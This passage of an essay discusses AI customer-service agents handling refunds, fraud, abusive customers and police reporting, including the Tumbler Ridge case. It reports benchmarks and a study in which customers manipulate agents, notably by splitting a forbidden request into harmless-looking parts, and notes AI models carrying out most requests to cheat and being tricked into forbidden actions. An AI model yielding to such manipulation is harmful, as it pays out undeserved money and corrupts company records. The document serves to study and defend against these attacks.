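If each claim is worth £200, the AI alone withholds £980,000 from honest customers to stop £360,000 of fraud. The careful employee's review cuts the amount withheld from honest customers to £98,000 and the fraud stopped to £324,000. At ten minutes a claim, 6,700 reviews take about 1,100 hours, or roughly £22,000 at £20 an hour. The review is clearly worthwhile if honest customers' money counts. But a wrongly refused refund appears in the store's accounts as money kept, so a manager judged on refund costs alone would prefer to leave the AI unchecked.

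The second check only helps this much if the employee learns something the AI didn't know. If she sees the same photograph as the AI, along with its verdict, she will tend to repeat its mistakes. The AI executive in Anthropic's shop shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots for much the same reason. A store could hide the AI's verdict from reviewers and mix unflagged claims in with the flagged ones, so that they can't assume a claim is suspicious just because it was sent to them.

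The same checker can be useful for one product and nearly useless for another. If 10% of claims for designer coats are fraudulent, 67% of the checker's flags are correct. If only 0.5% of claims for kettles are fraudulent, 8% of its flags are correct. A store may therefore need different settings for each product.

To deter fraud, an AI service may also need to catch less of it than its operator thinks. In the example of the £200 coat, the man stays honest once he believes that the chance of discovery is above 20%. A cautious checker that caught only half the frauds and flagged 0.5% of honest claims would still be well above that threshold. Among 100,000 claims, 2,000 of them fraudulent, it would flag 1,000 frauds and 490 honest customers, so 67% of its flags would be correct before anyone opened a parcel.

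### Keeping to the rules

Someone must first decide whether trying a coat on at home counts as wearing it. An AI agent can then state the rule as well as a clerk can. In the Paderborn study, making the rules known removed the difference between human and algorithmic checkers. The agent can also ask whether anyone has worn the coat outdoors. The man must then lie outright to get his refund, which people generally consider worse than keeping quiet.

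Refusing is harder, because customers argue. Human agents in the dice experiments turned down most requests to cheat, while the AI models carried out most of them. Developers now routinely test whether service agents follow a company's policy. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) treats *τ-bench* as central to this kind of testing. The benchmark gives an agent a written policy and tools for changing orders or bookings, and a second language model plays the customer. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the agent passes if the company's database ends up in the correct state. A stricter metric, pass^k, measures whether the agent behaves consistently when the same case is repeated k times.

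Consistency matters because a small failure rate adds up over repeated attempts. An agent that gets a case right 94% of the time will get it right eight times in a row only 61% of the time, if the attempts are independent, and a cheat needs it to fail only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and 70 people try, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will succeed.

Recent scores vary widely between models. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on customer-service cases with written policies, and had simulated customers of different temperaments bring the same case. The table gives these scores, out of 100, for some of the models, along with each model's average across customer service, health, coding, mathematics and finance.

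| Model | Customer service | Average of five fields |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 | 94.15 | 72.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.26 | 72.62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.74 | 79.57 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.68 | 74.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.71 | 77.66 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.66 | 71.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 60.54 | 70.52 |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.66 | 54.23 |

A model's general ability is a poor guide to its customer service results. GPT-6 Astra ranked first of the 20 models in coding and mathematics but tenth in customer service, and MiniMax M3 ranked first in health but last in customer service. An operator should therefore test models on its own refund rules before choosing one.

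The scores measure whether the agent completed the case within policy, not specifically whether it resisted cheating. An agent loses marks both for refusing a deserved refund and for granting an undeserved one, and a store needs to know which mistake its agent is making. Simulated customers also tend to be unrealistically cooperative, which *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias".

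Other benchmarks make the customers more difficult. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), some customers cite urgent deadlines, keep demanding a manager or ask the agent to skip a required step. The customers in *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) go further and try to trick the agent into taking forbidden actions and making misleading entries in the company's database. To handle those cases correctly, an agent should need to verify what customers tell it.

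*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) examined customers who manipulate AI agents for money. Zhang wrote 100 manipulative messages across ten kinds of service and sent them to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, and DeepSeek v3.2 complied most often. The most reliable technique split a forbidden request into parts that each looked harmless, so an agent has to consider a customer's requests together. Zhang scored only the first reply, and the agents had no tools, so the test doesn't show what persistent customers could obtain from an agent that controls real money. GPT-5 and Claude also acted as judges, so they scored their own answers as well as the other models'.

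No model in these tests is reliable enough to be the only safeguard on payments to customers. Ordinary software can enforce a limit that the model cannot change. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a benchmark for complaint handling, caps goodwill payments at $200 a case to resemble the authority of front-line staff. A store would need a limit per customer too, or someone could open ten cases and collect $2,000. However, these limits will also restrict honest customers with unusual problems.

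### Ending abusive conversations

A clerk can tell an abusive customer that she will serve him once he calms down, and her manager can ask him to leave. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, a limited version of this power in its own chat app. They could end a conversation as a last resort, when a user stayed abusive or kept demanding harmful material after several attempts to redirect him. Anthropic told them not to end a conversation if the user might be about to hurt himself or someone else. A user whose conversation was ended could start a new one immediately. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly because it thought the models' own welfare might matter, not to reduce misconduct.

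Abuse is harder to handle at a refund desk because the man who is swearing may be owed £200. If the agent just closes the chat, he will probably ring the call centre in a worse mood. It would be better to tell him when to expect a decision, then end the chat but keep the claim open. If he rings anyway, the employee who answers should be able to see what happened and be allowed to hang up too.

Many customers who swear are just frustrated. *Context2Agent Bench* includes customers who are annoyed and impatient but still answer factual questions, and an agent should keep serving them. A threat against an employee should go to a person, even if the agent has ended the chat. There seem to be no published figures on whether ending conversations reduces abuse of human staff. A company could find out by letting its agent end conversations in a random half of cases and comparing how many abusive calls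 follow in each half.

### Protecting other people

Bus conductors protected the upper deck from vandalism and shop clerks protect scarves from theft, although guarding is not the main purpose of either job. An AI agent in a chat window can't protect either. If the service has premises, the operator has to send someone to walk round them now and then, or accept more damage and lock up whatever is worth stealing.

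An AI agent can protect people affected by a conversation they aren't part of. For example, if it pays refunds only to the card that bought the goods, a thief who has taken over someone's account gains nothing by asking for one, however persuasive the thief is.

Protecting a customer from himself is more difficult. As at the cryptocurrency kiosks, an AI agent can ask the questions a teller would, but a scammer may have coached the victim, so the agent also needs the power to delay a payment. An employee should then call the customer back. Some delays will affect people with real emergencies, so customers also need a quick way to reach someone who can release the money.

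### Passing a case to someone who can act

Escalation fails when the person who receives the case has little power to act, as with the Dutch ticket officers who couldn't fine anyone and the London kiosk staff who couldn't arrest robbers. An AI refund agent has the same weakness if it passes a suspicious claim to an employee who may only repeat the policy. The employee needs authority to pay, refuse or investigate the claim.

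When a customer asks for a manager, an AI agent has an advantage over human staff because it can hand over the whole conversation at once. The customer shouldn't be able to start over with a story the agent has already disproved. But the agent shouldn't keep customers from a human indefinitely either, since some people who demand a manager are right. If nobody is free to hear them, the company will be tempted to let the agent approve everything, just as London Underground stations without visible staff left their gates open.

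Most service agents escalate problems to a supervisor. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots also have to decide when to go to the police, and a case in Canada has made this the most disputed guardian function.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), but the company's leaders decided that the case didn't meet their threshold for doing so. OpenAI banned the user but didn't report the case to anyone.

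The following February, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the authorities. The victims were the attacker's mother and half-brother, five students and a teacher. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that around two dozen others were injured and that the attacker also died.

About two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. The attacker had then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning users missed. The company discovered it only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack.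 She said the company would report the first account today.

She said the revision began several months before the letter, and therefore before the attack. When a company lowers its threshold, it could re-examine the accounts it recently banned under the old one. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review, which might have been the last good chance to tell the police about this user.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Families of seven victims sued the company that month. Thirty more complaints followed in September, alleging that executives responsible for public relations had overruled the safety team. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told NPR that this was false and that the executive named in the complaints had no part in the original decision.

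British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit in California later in September. OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. So the public can't judge how clear the warning was. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that every claim is still untested and that no court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

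### For and against telling the police

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's current rules. Automated systems flag an account, and trained reviewers read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI tries to find and close the user's other accounts, and users can appeal. It tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

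The published standard doesn't seem to have changed much. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes an earlier version in which human moderators could already contact the police about an imminent threat. The main change is in how reviewers interpret "imminent", which outsiders can't see from the wording.

The case for reporting is strong when a company knows something alarming that nobody else does. A ban stops a user from using one account to plan an attack, but it doesn't stop the attack. In this case the user opened another account, so the ban displaced the conversations, in the sense used for stolen cars. Police can speak to the family, look for weapons or at least connect the report with what they already know. It is still uncertain whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later.

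The privacy case starts from the number of innocent people involved. Imagine that one in a million of a chatbot's 500 million users is planning an attack. A system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everybody else, which is far more accurate than the refund checker. It flags 450 planners and about 50,000 other people. If human reviewers are as good as the careful employee at the refund desk, they send the police the names of 405 planners and about 5,000 people who weren't planning anything. More than nine in ten reports are then wrong. (These rates are invented too.)

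That may still be acceptable if each report leads to a polite conversation, given what the other reports might prevent. It is much less acceptable if each report leads to an armed raid or a permanent police file. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the police do with a report, which the company can't control.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lower thresholds for reporting users to police in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He accepts that, in hindsight, reporting would have been better than just banning the account. But he argues that a duty to report chatbot conversations could spread to emails and stored documents, because nearly everything people write now passes through a technology company. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler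 Ridge tragedy*). He would instead make companies publish their standards and how many reports they make each year.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the people checking the safety systems are the same people who profit from the technology. He wants independent authorities to oversee them. The published standards Geist proposes would help such an authority, so the two proposals are compatible. The main disagreement is over how sure a company must be before it gives someone's name to the police.

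Canada's government introduced a bill on 10 June 2026 that deals with some of this. Chatbot services would have to take emergency measures in crises and reduce the risk of harmful output, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. They would also have to describe any procedure for alerting the police and disclose how often they use it, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. A headline by Geist indicates that by the autumn, the House of Commons had debated the bill for three days and committee hearings were about to begin.

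Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, objects in the Epoch Times that companies facing fines of up to 3% of global revenue will report innocent people as a precaution. By his own account, the relevant section requires a company to disclose any criteria it has for going to the police, so it doesn't directly require reports. He is probably right about the incentive, though, because unclear duties and large fines usually make companies cautious.

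A useful annual report would include the number of reports to the police, how many of them the police considered justified, and how many users whom reviewers decided not to report went on to hurt someone. The number of reports alone would not settle the argument. The public knows about the Tumbler Ridge account because of what its owner did, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts it banned whose owners hurt no one.

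A store's refund agent will seldom face anything this difficult. If a customer writes that he is coming to the store with a knife, he has sent the threat directly to the company, and the people in danger are its employees. The store should warn them and call the police. Detecting the threat requires only reading messages addressed to the store, so most of the privacy objections don't apply.

### Records and honest mistakes

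When railways remove guards, some incidents are no longer recorded. An AI agent has the opposite problem because it can record everything, including its mistakes. The British shoppers whom stores wrongly treated as thieves had trouble clearing their names partly because the error was in a database. A refund agent should record the reason for each flag and its result, and delete the flag if a reviewer clears the customer. Old, unconfirmed flags should expire.

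Appeals need a human reviewer who didn't make the original decision. Reviewing only the decisions that customers appeal isn't enough, because many honest customers won't appeal over a small refund. Appeals also won't reveal fraud that the checker missed, because the customers who committed it have no reason to complain.

To find missed fraud, the store has to inspect some unflagged parcels at random. In the base-rate example, 200 of the 93,300 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so inspecting 1,000 parcels would find about two. That is too few to estimate the miss rate with any confidence, but the inspection would reveal a large problem, such as a new trick that lets hundreds of cheats through.

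Other records should help the agent avoid accusing anyone. The refund agent could point out that the order number belongs to a different coat, much as self-checkouts prompt shoppers about a missed scan. Some simulated customers in *Context2Agent Bench* state a date or an amount wrongly and correct it in their next message. People often do this, and an agent that treats every changed answer as a lie would flag many who had only made a mistake.

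Helpful prompts can also show dishonest customers what to say. If the agent says that it can only refund a coat with a fault, a customer may invent one. A clerk who asks "What was wrong with it?" reveals less about the refund rule. The agent should get the customer's own account before explaining the available remedies, though this conflicts somewhat with stating the rules early. A reasonable compromise is to state the general rule and the penalty for false claims at the start, but leave out the exact answers that trigger a payment.

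### Who answers for a failure

Two companies are usually responsible for an AI service agent. The developer trains the underlying model, and the operator connects the model to its own customers, rules and money. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT. At the refund desk, the department store is the operator, and the developer may not know about the coat refund.

The customer should be able to hold the store responsible, whatever went wrong in the software. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it is hard to see why a store should escape a promise because software made it instead of an employee.

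The store and the developer can then reasonably divide the loss according to what each could have prevented. The store chose how much money the agent could pay out, which records it could see and who would review its flags. If the store allowed unlimited refunds, it can hardly blame the developer when somebody talks the agent into a refund. But the store can't retrain the model, so the developer bears more of the blame if an update makes the agent vulnerable to tricks that the earlier version resisted, or if the developer advertised a resistance to manipulation that the model doesn't have. The store should still repeat its tests after every update.

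Failures are most likely where both companies could act and each assumes that the other will. A threat made in a refund chat might appear in the store's transcripts and also trigger the developer's monitoring, if the developer monitors that service. In Felson's terms, responsibility for handling the threat would be diffuse, so the contract should name the company that reads flagged threats and the person who calls the police.

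According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the Canadian bill would be among the country's first laws to impose safety duties on chatbot operators. Most of the lawsuits so far are of little help to a store because they concern general-purpose chatbots and physical harm. NPR counted more than 30 of them against AI companies before the September complaints, and most involved ChatGPT.

### What an operator can leave out

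Few services need all eight functions in full. A shop that sells £10 phone cases by post has no public space to protect, and it may not be worth verifying most of its refund claims. If an inspection costs £3 and 2% of claims are fraudulent, the expected loss to fraud is only 20p per claim. Inspections would pay for themselves only if more than 30% of claims were fraudulent, ignoring any deterrent effect. The shop should still inspect a few parcels and limit the refunds each customer can claim without an inspection, because fraud may rise once customers learn that claims aren't checked.

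The phone-case shop can make that choice because it bears the loss itself. An operator has a much weaker case for leaving out a function when the failure would harm other people, as with the South Korean shop owners who refused to install door checks. A store that skips the second check on flagged claims harms honest customers when the AI is wrong, and one that provides no way to reach a person leaves scam victims to deal with the consequences alone.

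Most service operators can reasonably do without monitoring for violent intentions, beyond acting on threats they happen to receive. An AI refund agent doesn't need to ask customers about their state of mind or search old chats for signs of danger. If it did, it would find very few attackers and wrongly suspect many other people, and customers might stop telling it what was wrong with their purchases.
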